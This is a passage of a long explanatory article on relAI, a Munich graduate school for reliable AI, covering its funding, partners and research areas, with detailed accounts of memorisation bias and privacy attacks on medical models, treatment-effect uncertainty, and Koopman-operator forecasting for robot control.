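# relAI's application domains: reliable AI in medicine, robotics and algorithmic decision-making

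## What relAI is and how its application domains are organised

relAI, in full the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI, is a graduate school in Munich for master's students and doctoral researchers who work on making artificial intelligence dependable. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) run it together. Germany's federal research ministry pays for it through the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), an association of German universities and their student bodies. relAI is not a university of its own. Its master's students enrol in an ordinary degree course at TUM or LMU, and the school adds money, supervision, courses and contacts on top.

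Most present-day AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This makes them capable, but it also makes their reliability hard to guarantee. A model that reads X-rays well at one hospital can do worse at another with a different scanner, and there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to find. relAI groups such problems under safety, security, privacy and responsibility. It studies them partly as general mathematical and algorithmic questions, which it calls foundations, and partly in particular fields of use, which it calls application domains. The original domains are medicine and healthcare, robotics and interacting systems, and algorithmic decision-making.

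### Origins, funding and size

relAI came out of a national competition. Universities sent in 18 proposals for AI graduate schools and DAAD chose three, as TUM (2022) announced on 18 May of that year. The other two winners were ELIZA, which TU Darmstadt coordinates and which concentrates on machine learning and autonomous systems, and SECAI, at TU Dresden and Leipzig University, which works on building AI into chips and devices. All three carry the name of the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. The programme is as much about people as about research: the aim, according to DAAD's *More talented AI specialists for Germany*, is to draw young specialists from around the world and keep them in the country.

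LMU's *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* (2022) gives relAI's share of the funding as 13.8 million euros for the years up to 2027. DAAD gave a figure of 24 million for all three schools, with a ceiling of 3 million a year for each. If each school received 13.8 million, the total would be over 41 million, so the 24 million can hardly be the full amount, and TUM described it as "initial funding". relAI's funding began in July 2022. Spread from then to the end of 2027, 13.8 million is about 2.5 million a year, which is below the ceiling.

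relAI's founding directors are Stephan Günnemann, professor of data analytics and machine learning at TUM, and Gitta Kutyniok, who holds the chair for mathematical foundations of AI at LMU. According to LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022), the steering committee also includes Frauke Kreuter and Eyke Hüllermeier from LMU, as well as Sandra Hirche and Daniel Rückert. The school's office is in the Munich Data Science Institute, a TUM research institute. TUM's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in reliable AI* describes control and coordination as shared with LMU.

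The first students started in October 2022, before relAI officially opened on 26 July 2023 with the Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, in attendance. Kutyniok said at the time that it had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates, and TUM (2023) quotes her as saying it offered 15 master's places and 10 doctoral positions a year. Nil Ayday, who joined as a master's student in the first cohort, remembers it having twelve students. If relAI has admitted one cohort a year since 2022, the students who started in October 2025 were the fourth.

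The school has grown since. The most recent figures come from a job notice with a June 2026 deadline, the Munich Data Science Institute's *Coordinator of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable Artificial Intelligence*. It lists more than 100 master's and doctoral researchers at any one time, supervised by more than 50 professors. An undated profile, DAAD's *Zuse School relAI*, still lists 33 fellows, relAI's word for the established researchers who belong to the school and supervise its students. The places available in 2023 would produce only about 60 students, based on 15 master's students a year for two years and ten doctoral researchers a year for three. Either the intake has risen or, more likely, the hundred includes many "associated" students, whose salaries come from elsewhere.

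It is uncertain how long relAI will last. The coordinator's contract runs to 31 December 2027, and the job includes preparing the application for funding after that date.

### Four concerns across the research areas

DAAD gives each of the four concerns a short definition, and they are easier to tell apart with an example beside each.

Safety means designing AI tools so that they cause no harm or danger. The Munich Data Science Institute gives the example of robots that must not endanger life. A robot arm that shares a workbench with a person has to stop before it hits the person's hand, even when the hand is in a position that never came up in training.

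Security requires the system to withstand attacks and information leaks. Engineers therefore have to consider people who want it to fail, such as a prankster who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera mistakes it for a different sign.

Privacy is about protecting data and keeping it confidential. If a hospital trains a model on patients' records, an outsider who queries the model should not be able to work out whose records were used.

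Responsibility is the most loosely defined of the four, and covers ways of building social norms and ethical principles into AI systems. For example, an employment office might use a computer to rank jobseekers for a training course. The ranking could be accurate on average but still rest on grounds that no official could defend to the person ranked last.

TUM describes each research area as covering all four of these concerns, which makes sixteen combinations across the foundations and the three original domains. In robotics, for example, safety means that a machine does not injure anyone, and in medicine it means that a wrong prediction does not lead to a wrong treatment. In algorithmic decision-making, the harm may be that a person in need gets no help. In the foundations, safety becomes a theoretical question, such as whether anyone can prove an upper limit on how often a certain type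 of model errs.

The sixteen cells are unlikely to be equally full. Privacy, for example, matters more for hospital records than for a robot's joint positions. Some problems also involve more than one cell. If a patient's older data in the training set shifts a model's prediction about that same patient's new data, what looks at first like a privacy problem is also a safety problem.

The line between foundations and domains is also blurry in practice. TUM's page lists one engineering chair's relAI topics as risk-aware optimisation, diffusion models for control and operator representations of dynamical systems. An operator representation describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule that acts on functions of the system's state. A mathematician can study such a rule for its own sake, and a control engineer can use it to steer a machine. The work is therefore hard to place on either side of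 the grid, which is probably a good sign for relAI's purposes.

### How the school tries to join method and use

relAI relies mainly on supervision to connect its research on methods with its application domains. In an interview with DAAD soon after the funding began, Günnemann explained that experts in methods and experts in applications supervise the doctoral students together. For example, one supervisor may know which guarantees a method can give, while the other knows which errors do damage in a clinic or on a factory floor. External partners also join the supervision team and advise on the technical side of the thesis and on the student's personal development.

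Each master's student works with one fellow and a doctoral candidate who acts as mentor, and may write the thesis in cooperation with a company. The rest of the curriculum consists of lectures and seminars (optional for doctoral candidates), industry internships and stays abroad, and courses in soft skills and science communication.

Günnemann, who has worked in an industrial research department, says that "Industry has a good knowledge of the real-life problems". He thinks AI suits cooperation with companies because there is always a concrete objective. In his account, relAI takes problems from practice and provides methods in return. The second part was still a plan at the time, as relAI intended "in the medium term" to work with companies closely enough for them to try out its methods. relAI's structure also makes it possible for a company's problem to change the theory, but does not guarantee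 it, and only the research in each domain can show whether this happens.

The funding is meant to take students from a master's to a doctorate without a break. According to DAAD's *Context and programme objectives*, master's students at the Zuse Schools receive up to 992 euros a month for up to two years, and those who do excellent work can then move into a paid three-year doctoral post. Ayday took this route. She came from Turkey for her master's and stayed for a doctorate (Lüber, 2026, *Deep tech needs deep thinking*). Her supervisor, Debarghya Ghoshdastidar, works on the theory of machine learning, so she is closer to the school's foundational research than to its application domains.

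Associated doctoral candidates follow the same curriculum and receive travel grants from relAI, but third-party funding covers their salaries. One of their supervisors must already be a fellow. Research can therefore be tied to the school in different ways. relAI may have paid the researcher, the researcher may be an associated member with outside funding, or the only link may be that a fellow supervised the work. The last tie is the weakest because fellows run their own groups with their own grants, often alongside posts at other Munich institutions, and it would be wrong to credit the school with everything they publish.

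### The partners, and what they are known to do

DAAD lists fourteen academic and seventeen industrial partners of relAI. Most of the academic partners are data science and AI centres abroad where students can go for research stays, including those at Stanford, Princeton, New York University and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. Thirteen of the industrial partners are companies in the usual sense. Of the other four, three belong to the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's organisation for applied research, and one is UnternehmerTUM, a centre for start-ups.

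DAAD does not sort the partners by application domain. The following grouping goes by each organisation's main business and is only a rough guide.

| Type | Partners |
|---|---|
| Medical | Siemens Healthineers (scanners and diagnostics), ImFusion (medical imaging software), Helmholtz Munich (health research) |
| Engineering | BMW, VW, Bosch, Denso, Siemens, Infineon, Linde |
| Finance, data and software | Allianz, Munich Re, Celonis, Google, SAP |

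Helmholtz Munich is on the academic list and was also part of the original consortium. DAAD's list is evidently incomplete, because it omits the business software company SAP, whose cooperation with relAI was announced separately. The first two groups match medicine and robotics fairly well, while the third fits algorithmic decision-making less closely. Insurers make decisions about people based on predictions, but their presence on a partner list does not show that Allianz or Munich Re has worked on such decisions with anyone at relAI.

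For most of the partners, the listing is the only information available. SAP is the best-documented exception. TUM's *SAP partners with Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI)* describes a series of workshops where students present their research to SAP employees and other industry partners, and a networking event where SAP, BMW, Infineon and ImFusion discuss their own work with students. The Munich Data Science Institute's *Fruitful scientific interaction between relAI, MDSI and SAP* describes an afternoon of short talks, including one in which Max Beier, a relAI doctoral student in Hirche's group, argued for linear-operator methods in dynamical systems. His subject is far from business software, so a partner group need not belong to a single domain.

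relAI also helped to organise a career fair for AI and data science, which TUM dates to 23 October 2025. All of these are meetings. They show that students and companies talk to each other, which is worth something, particularly for recruitment. They are not the company trials that Günnemann had in mind in 2022.

Juan Carlos Perdomo, a computer scientist now at New York University, says in DAAD's *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence* that a relAI researcher's stay benefited his own work and led to a joint publication, which won an award at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

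### Learning and Instruction, the newest area

On 24 November 2025, at relAI's annual symposium in Munich, Enkelejda Kasneci presented "Learning & Instruction", a new research area that adds to the three original domains. Kasneci directs the TUM Center for Educational Technologies. According to the center's *relAI Symposium 2025*, the area will cover how reliable AI can change learning and teaching through tutoring systems, digital learning assistants and feedback that adapts to the student.

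That winter's call for doctoral researchers, which the scholarship site Afroscientric reposted as *PhD Positions in Reliable AI*, already listed Learning & Instruction as one of five research areas, alongside the foundations and the three older domains. Applications closed on 13 January 2026 and the earliest start was 1 April, so anyone recruited through that call under the new heading has been at work for only months.

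Official descriptions are not fully up to date. DAAD refers to "four core application domains" but lists only the original three, adding that work is under way to launch a field for learning and instruction. LMU's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI)* still lists three. The learning and instruction area seems to be established in name but still at an early stage.

Its most visible activity so far is a symposium on the future of learning, which relAI and Kasneci's centre held on 8 June 2026. Fairness and privacy came up there, as they would in any of the domains. But the TUM Center for Educational Technologies also reports a worry that AI can make students' work look more polished while the students leave the thinking to it. This worry does not fit neatly into the grid, because a tutoring program could keep its data confidential, resist every attack and give only correct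 answers, and its users might still learn less than they would have without it. One could class this as a safety problem, because it harms students, or as a responsibility problem, because it fails to respect the purpose of education. Dominik Petko of the University of Zurich said on one of the panels that schools and universities have to decide when to use AI and when to turn it off.

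## Medicine: when a model has already seen the patient

Many people whose records are used to train a medical AI model later return as patients. Germany's national breast cancer screening programme, for example, uses a model that was trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. A woman whose healthy mammogram was in the training set may have the same model read her next several mammograms.

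Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* that the old record can affect the new reading, and that the prediction tends to move towards the patient's earlier state of health. They call this memorisation bias. The shift does no harm, and may even help, if the patient is as healthy as before, but it can hide an illness that has developed since.

Moritz Knolle, who led the study, is a doctoral researcher at the Chair for AI in Healthcare and Medicine, which is part of both TUM and TUM University Hospital. TUM's profile page *Moritz Knolle* lists him as a member of relAI. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* names his supervisor as Daniel Rückert, who sits on relAI's steering committee. The acknowledgements list the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre as a provider of computing resources and do not mention relAI funding,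 so the study is connected to relAI through Knolle's and Rückert's membership. The co-authors' other institutions are Imperial College London, the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam and the Munich Center for Machine Learning. The group is based at TUM's hospital, but the patient data come from two hospitals in Boston.

### Memorisation and the attack that exploits it

A model trained on chest X-rays learns what pneumonia generally looks like, but it can also memorise individual images. In the technical sense, memorisation means that the model's answer on an X-ray depends on whether that X-ray was in the training set. This can happen without the model storing a copy of the image. Researchers measure this by training models with and without the X-ray and comparing their predictions on it.

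Research by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang suggests that the most accurate models need to memorise some of their training data, so memorisation is not simply a sign of careless training. Medical data contain many unusual kinds of case that appear only once or twice. One example is too few to learn a general rule from, but a model that fits it closely will do better when a similar patient turns up.

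The best-known danger is to privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a patient's record submits it to the model and tries to work out from the output whether the record was in the training set. Models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. If a model gives an answer with 98% confidence, and comparable models trained without the record give about 90%, the attacker has some evidence that the record was in the training set.

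Membership in a training set may reveal little if the data came from the general population, but some models learn from a narrow group. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that predicts from blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training set had cancer, so knowing that someone was in the set reveals that they had cancer too. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle imagines a former cancer patient whose insurer obtains such information years later and charges more, without the patient ever learning why.

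That study, which appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, is the direct forerunner of the work on memorisation bias. Earlier audits had mostly reported how well the attack works on average. Knolle's team trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets, every model on a random half of the patients, and gave each record its own score:

Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' confidence when the record was in the training set, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities when it was not. Confidence is measured on a logit scale, which stretches out values near 0 and 100%. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. If the two means are equal, the score is 0.5, which is no better than chance. If they are three standard deviations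 apart, it is about 0.98. Each patient gets the score of their most exposed record, because one record is enough to reveal that the patient's data was used in training.

On average, the attack did little better than guessing, but it was almost always right for a small number of patients. On a dataset of skin images, no image scored 0.95 or above with the smallest network, while about one in ten did with a much larger network that used sharper images. Small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. In emergency-department data, for instance, the share of records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, was more than twice as high in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset.

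How serious this is depends on what the attacker already knows. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), argue that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially when the training records are de-identified. They would worry far more if an attack worked with much less information about the person. Knolle and colleagues tested a similar case by blanking out everything in the emergency record except age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack became less successful overall but still worked very well on some patients.

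### Alice and the two hundred models

Unlike membership inference, memorisation bias can do harm without an attacker if a patient whose data was used in training comes back. The new record is not in the training set, but two electrocardiograms or chest X-rays of the same person have a lot in common, so the new one can act as a partial cue for the old one.

The paper illustrates this with an invented patient, Alice. Three of her electrocardiograms, all showing a normal heart rhythm, went into a model's training set. She now returns with an anterior infarct, a heart attack in the front wall of the heart. A model trained on her old recordings gives the infarct a much lower probability than one trained without them, and a doctor relying on the first model might miss it.

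To find out whether real patients are in Alice's position, Knolle and colleagues split each patient's records by time, making the older ones available for training and keeping the newer ones only for testing. They then trained 200 models per dataset, each on the older records of a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 models. For each patient, this works like a randomised trial in which the "treatment" is being in the training set. The other patients also vary from model to model, but their influence largely cancels out over the 100 models trained with the patient and the 100 trained without.

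Each model returns a list of probabilities, one for each condition. For every newer record, the researchers compared the 100 lists from models trained with the patient and the 100 from models trained without, using a measure called energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within the first group) − (average distance within the second group)

If being in the training set makes no difference, lists from different groups are about as far apart as lists from the same group, and E is close to zero. The researchers tested whether E was larger than chance would explain, correcting for the large number of records. As a check, they divided the 200 models at random and found that no record had a significant E in any of the four datasets.

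| Dataset | Records | Patients | Main type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-ECG | 799,981 electrocardiograms | 161,332 | Vision transformer |
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,522 chest X-rays | 61,868 | Convolutional network |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency-department records | 201,213 | Random forest |
| Harvard-Emory ECG Database | 10,457,413 electrocardiograms | 1,802,104 | Vision transformer |

Vision transformers and convolutional networks are neural networks. A random forest is an older method that averages the answers of many decision trees, and it remains popular for clinical data in tables.

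### Small on average, large for a few

Memorisation bias appeared in all four datasets. How common it was depended heavily on the type of model. The researchers showed this by using three types to predict outcomes such as hospital admission from the emergency-department records.

| Model | Newer records significantly changed | Largest shift, in percentage points | Accuracy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
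| Random forest | 2.25% | 16.7 | 83.4% |
| Tabular neural network | 0.12% | 10.2 | 83.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.04% | 1.2 | 82.5% |

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The neural network matched the random forest's AUROC but had less than a tenth as many affected records. Even if the best possible accuracy requires some memorisation, most of the random forest's memorisation does not seem to have improved its accuracy here. For data of this kind, a hospital could apparently avoid much of the problem by choosing a different model.

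The average shift was small across the datasets, but for some records the predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. The effect generally became rarer and weaker as more time passed between the last training record and the new one. In the Harvard-Emory database, which goes back to the 1980s, however, some predictions were still significantly different after more than 25 years. Few patients have records spanning that long, so nobody can estimate very precisely how often this happens.

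A changed probability matters to a patient only if it changes a decision, so the researchers set a decision threshold for each condition and measured the models' sensitivity (the share of ill patients flagged) and specificity (the share of patients without the condition correctly cleared). When patients returned with a condition absent from their older records, models trained on those records had significantly lower sensitivity. When patients returned in unchanged health, both sensitivity and specificity were higher than they would otherwise have been.

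These comparisons cover only newer records on which the researchers had detected memorisation, so the loss of sensitivity does not apply to returning patients in general. They also chose the dividing line between old and new records so that new conditions would be more common after it than in ordinary practice. They call the number of missed diagnoses in the simulation modest and say it shows that the effect exists and its direction, not how often it would occur in a clinic. No doctor was involved in the decisions. A doctor might catch some of the errors or trust the model too much.

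The small average is still poor reassurance, because large shifts disappear when averaged over many thousands of records. A one-point shift matters only to a patient already near the threshold, but a 70-point shift can reverse almost any decision. The average also mixes errors with accidental improvements. Most returning patients' health has not changed, so an ordinary clinical trial could find that the model does better on people from its training set and miss the harm to those who have fallen ill, the people screening is meant to find. Knolle and colleagues conclude that trials would have to analyse new conditions separately.

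A patient's history is useful information, but a memorising model doesn't use it as a good doctor would. A cardiologist with Alice's old recordings would compare them with the new one, and the difference would itself be evidence of an infarct. The memorising model's answer instead shifts towards the old result. The doctor using the model also cannot tell that the history is affecting the answer, let alone how much.

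### Why hospitals cannot simply leave these patients out

Hospitals usually cannot solve this problem by avoiding the use of a model on patients whose records helped train it, because the people who prepare medical training data remove names and other identifying details. This protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents both hospitals and patients from easily telling who was in the training set. Patients rarely hear that a particular model used their data, since developers often work under broad consent or a waiver of consent.

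A hospital could keep a list of contributors and check it before using the model, but the list would disclose what de-identification is meant to hide. The hospital could also run membership inference attacks on its own patients to find those at risk, but this would take a lot of computing power, and any patient the test missed would remain unprotected. Excluding people also gets less practical as training sets grow, because a model trained on nearly everyone could be used on hardly anyone. The EU's AI Act adds to the difficulty by requiring training data to reflect the geographical and contextual setting in which a system will be used, which developers can most easily achieve by collecting data from the same population.

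Differential privacy avoids the need to identify anyone. While the model trains, the method caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. The formal guarantee compares two training sets that differ by one record. For every set S of possible trained models,

P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ

where δ is tiny and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, the record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. But this protects one record, and patients often have several. For a patient with three records, roughly the average in the MIMIC-ECG training data, the factor becomes e³, or about 20.

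The experiments support this. When Knolle and colleagues protected each record separately, they still found many significant changes at ε = 1, the strongest setting they tried. They then protected whole patients by keeping only each patient's most recent training record. In MIMIC-ECG, this left no affected newer records at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and two at ε = 1,000. The larger Harvard-Emory database had none at any setting. The theorem guarantees practically nothing at ε = 1,000, so the good result there is only an empirical observation.

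Stronger privacy protection lowered diagnostic performance in these experiments, although TUM quotes Georg Kaissis, a senior author of both studies, as saying that differential privacy does not affect the model's calculations. Part of the loss probably comes from discarding more than two thirds of the records, which a better method might avoid. The researchers also had to use a smaller network, with 1.9 million parameters instead of 14 million, because the experiments required so much computation.

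It is uncertain how the problem will develop as models grow. In a preliminary workshop paper, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2025) enlarged a model for retinal scans from 1.5 million to 80 million parameters and found that many more patients were affected. The later study does not test model size directly, and it covers only models that assign diagnoses or outcomes to a record. The extent of the problem in other models, such as large language models, is still unknown.

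### How many patients does a treatment help?

Knolle could find out how a model would have behaved without Alice's records by training another model. When a patient takes a drug and recovers, a doctor can't repeat the illness without the drug to find out whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

Valentyn Melnychuk, a doctoral researcher at LMU, works on this problem. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as an "associated PhD student" at relAI since 2023, so his salary comes from elsewhere. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar, 2024) examines how a treatment's effect varies among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much data one collects.

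Suppose that in a very large trial 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% without it. The average benefit is 20 percentage points, but it does not follow that the treatment helps 20% of patients. At least two quite different populations would produce the same result:

| Type of patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 20% | 60% |
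| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 40% |
| Does not recover either way | 40% | 0% |

In both populations, the first two rows add up to 60%, the recovery rate with treatment, and the first and third rows add up to 40%, the rate without it. The treatment helps 20% of patients in population A and harms nobody, while in population B it helps 60% and prevents the other 40% from recovering. The share who benefit can be anything from 20% to 60%, and a larger trial would not narrow the range, because it would only measure the same two recovery rates more precisely.

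The same reasoning works for outcomes on a scale. If 70% of patients would have a blood pressure of 140 or less with a drug, and 50% would have 150 or more without it, at least 20% of patients must be in both groups. The drug lowers these patients' blood pressure by at least 10 points. Repeating the argument with every pair of cut-offs 10 points apart gives the best lower limit of this kind.

Estimating such limits is harder when the data come from ordinary medical records, because doctors do not assign treatments at random. Melnychuk (2026), in *Tutorial*, illustrates the problem with the example of sunscreen use, which is correlated with drowning because both are more common on sunny days. The usual remedy is to compare patients who are alike in all relevant respects. This requires, among other things, that every kind of patient has some chance of getting either treatment and that the records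 contain every factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Data can in principle confirm the first condition but not the second.

Melnychuk and colleagues propose an estimator for the limits, the AU-learner. It first estimates how likely each kind of patient was to receive the treatment, and how outcomes are distributed with and without it. Both estimates will contain errors. Putting the estimated outcomes straight into the formula for the limits would carry their errors into the result. The AU-learner adds a correction that makes it "Neyman-orthogonal", meaning that small errors in the two initial estimates have only a second-order effect on the result. Very roughly, a 10% error changes the result by about 1%. The AU-learner is also doubly robust, so with enough data it can still get the limits right if one of the two initial estimates is wrong.

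The range remains 20% to 60% because its limits are "sharp", meaning no method can tighten them without further assumptions. But the AU-learner estimates the limits for patients with particular characteristics, and the range may be narrow for some groups. For example, if 95% of a group recover with treatment and 5% without it, the share who benefit must be between 90% and 95%. Melnychuk and colleagues last revised the paper in March 2026.

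### What the two cases gave back to theory

The standard definition of memorisation applies only to the training records themselves, so it does not cover Alice's infarct, which was not in the training data. Knolle's team therefore had to extend the definition to later records from the same person. The extended version also makes sense outside medicine, for instance for a bank whose customers apply for credit repeatedly. The study gives researchers on differential privacy a practical reason to protect people instead of records, but how to do so on a large scale without losing too much accuracy remains unsolved. No theory yet predicts which patients a model will misjudge. The researchers suspect that the resemblance between old and new records explains part of the difference between datasets, but they have not tested this.

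Melnychuk's work produced a more complete result, an estimator with proven properties that does not require the treatment to be a drug. Machine-learning research on cause and effect had mostly studied average effects, which may be enough for a health service comparing two drugs. The question behind the estimator came from medicine, where a patient deciding whether to take a drug also wants to know the chance that it will help.

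## Robotics: models of motion that a controller can rely on

A robot's controller usually acts on a prediction immediately, without the review a doctor can give a medical model's prediction. Many times a second, it predicts where the arm or leg will be a moment later and chooses a motor command accordingly. Engineers traditionally derive the model behind these predictions from the laws of mechanics. Where friction, soft materials or flowing water make that too hard, they can fit a model to recordings of the robot's motion.

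In robotics, as in medicine, a low average error is not enough to make a model reliable. If predictions are off by 1 millimetre in 99 cases out of 100 and by 10 centimetres in the remaining one, the average error is only about 2 millimetres, but the one bad prediction could drive the arm into someone's hand. The controller can also make errors worse. It uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors build up. It also chooses the command with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick commands whose results the model overestimates.

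Sandra Hirche's Chair of Information-oriented Control at TUM works on this problem. So far, its relAI-funded papers seem to focus more on operator representations than on its other two relAI topics, risk-aware optimisation and diffusion models for control.

### Making a nonlinear system linear

Take a system of two variables, where a prime marks the value one step later:

x₁′ = 0.9·x₁
x₂′ = 0.5·x₂ + x₁²

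The square makes the system nonlinear. Now track x₁² as a third variable, z. If x₁ shrinks to 0.9 of its value, its square shrinks to 0.81, so the rules become:

x₁′ = 0.9·x₁
x₂′ = 0.5·x₂ + z
z′ = 0.81·z

All three are linear because they only multiply variables by constants and add the results. From (1, 1), where z is also 1, the next step is (0.9, 1.5) with z = 0.81. The original rules give the same answer, so the new description is exact.

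The general version of this idea goes back to a 1931 paper by the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Let F be the rule that takes a state x to the next state, and let h be any quantity one can calculate from the state, such as the height of a robot's hand. The Koopman operator K turns h into a new function:

(Kh)(x) = h(F(x))

This function gives the value that h will have one step later. K is linear however complicated F is, because the next value of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their next values. K acts on functions, of which there are infinitely many, but a 3 × 3 matrix is enough in the example because K turns x₁, x₂ and x₁² into combinations of those same three functions.

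For prediction, linearity gives a formula for any number of steps t. With the starting values on the right-hand side, and 3.23 rounded from 1/0.31,

x₂ after t steps = 3.23·x₁²·0.81ᵗ + (x₂ − 3.23·x₁²)·0.5ᵗ

From (1, 1), the formula gives x₂ ≈ 0.39 after ten steps without calculating the nine steps in between. It also shows that the system settles down, since both 0.81ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ shrink towards zero. For control, planning can become a convex problem if the commands also enter linearly and the objective is, for example, to minimise the squared distance from a target. A search then cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal.

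Commands often do not enter the model linearly. If a motor adds u to x₁ at each step, the rule for z becomes z′ = 0.81·z + 1.8·x₁·u + u², which is no longer linear in the state and the command together.

Most systems also lack a finite set of functions that closes in this way. If the first rule were x₁′ = 0.9·x₁ − 0.1·x₁², the next value of x₁² would depend on x₁³ and x₁⁴, which would depend on still higher powers, without end. Dropping every power above x₁² would make the list finite but the predictions inaccurate. Starting from x₁ = 1, the shortened rule predicts 0.81 for the next x₁² when the true value is 0.64, and this error affects every later step.

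A slide in TUM's *Research Operator Learning* summarizes the chair's answer: "If we can handle infinite dimensions, we get linear models!" *Nonparametric Control Koopman Operators* (Bevanda, Driessen and colleagues, 2024) presents one way to do this, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. The recorded data then determine the model's functions, so engineers don't have to list them in advance. In numerical experiments, this method predicted motion more accurately than a common method with a fixed list, especially for systems with many variables. The paper comes from Hirche's chair and Eindhoven University of Technology, but it credits European and German research grants, not relAI.

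### Forecasts with a margin of error

relAI did help to fund the work that Bevanda, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Koopman-Equivariant Gaussian Processes*, describe. Their acknowledgements name the school alongside a European Research Council grant. TUM gives Max Beier's status since May 2024 as "Associate PhD", which presumably refers to relAI's associated membership. Hirche is a co-author too, and others work at Carnegie Mellon University and ETH Zürich.

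A Gaussian process is a learning method that returns a bell curve for each prediction. The centre of the curve is the best estimate, and its width shows the uncertainty. Engineers often use the method where safety matters, but usually to predict only one step ahead. To predict a second step, they have to pass the first bell curve through a nonlinear model, and the result is generally no longer a bell curve. To estimate that result, they can draw many random samples, which is slow, or use approximations without guaranteed accuracy over long forecasts.

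The Koopman description gets round this by writing the forecast y as a sum:

y(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ · e^(λⱼt) · gⱼ(x₀)

Here x₀ is the starting state, cⱼ are constants, λⱼ are rates of growth or decay, and gⱼ are unknown functions that the model has to learn. The formula for x₂ has the same form, with 0.81ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ as the time factors. All the nonlinearity is in the functions gⱼ, which apply only to the starting state. If the model predicts a bell curve for the value of each gⱼ, the weighted sum of these values also follows a bell curve at every time t. A formula therefore gives the uncertainty of a long forecast without sampling.

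The functions gⱼ should also have a property that Bevanda and colleagues call Koopman equivariance, which means that their values grow or shrink at a fixed rate along any path of the system. In the example, x₂ − 3.23·x₁² starts at −2.23 and is −1.11 one step later, half as large. The researchers build this property in by averaging. They evaluate an arbitrary function at points along the recent path, scale each value by the growth or decay expected since that point, and take the mean. If the function already has the property, the scaled values are all equal and averaging changes nothing. Otherwise, the procedure returns the closest function that has it.

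Their main theorem concerns how much data this saves. It uses the maximal information gain, which is the most that N noisy measurements could reveal about the unknown function. A smaller value means that there is less to learn. For a standard smooth kernel and a system with n state variables, the upper bounds grow as follows:

| Model | Growth with N |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process with time as an extra input | (log N)ⁿ⁺² |
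| Koopman sum | (log N)ⁿ⁺¹ |
| Koopman sum with equivariance | (log N) to the power n/θ + 1 |

The number θ is at least 1, and is larger when the eigenvalues of the system's operator fall off quickly. With ten variables and θ = 2, the exponents are 12, 11 and 6. With θ = 1, equivariance does not improve the rate. The theorem also assumes that the system does not return to earlier states within the time window considered. For a walking robot, whose legs repeat the same cycle, the window probably has to be shorter than one stride.

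The theorem is about efficiency and does not guarantee that a real robot will stay inside the predicted band. That depends on how well the kernel and the assumed noise match the robot.

The researchers tested their forecasts on simulated predator and prey populations, real temperature records and the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. They compared these forecasts with those from a Gaussian process that treats time as an extra input and from an older Koopman method. The table gives the root-mean-square error over five runs; lower is better.

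| Data | Training set | New method | Gaussian process | Older Koopman method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | Small | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Predator and prey | Large | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Simulated robot | Small | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Simulated robot | Large | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Temperature | Small | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Temperature | Large | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new method beat the ordinary Gaussian process every time. On the robot data, though, the older Koopman method was slightly better with both training sets. The new method did not benefit from more data, possibly because the large training sets required an approximation. The older method needed tuning by hand, and its long forecasts became much less accurate when the researchers added noise to the predator-prey data. Robot sensors are noisy, so that weakness could matter more in practice than a difference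 of 0.02 or 0.04 on the robot data.

These figures are average errors. They do not measure how often the true path lay inside the predicted band, and a cautious controller would need this information. The experiments also tested only forecasting, without a physical robot or a controller that used the predictions.

### From forecasting to control

*Infinitesimal Operator World Models* (Hoischen, Bevanda and colleagues, 2025) covers the next step, choosing commands. It uses offline reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns to control a system purely from old recordings. This is useful when trial and error could damage the robot or hurt someone. All but one of the authors work at Hirche's chair, and their funding comes from the DAAD programme behind relAI and from an EU project.

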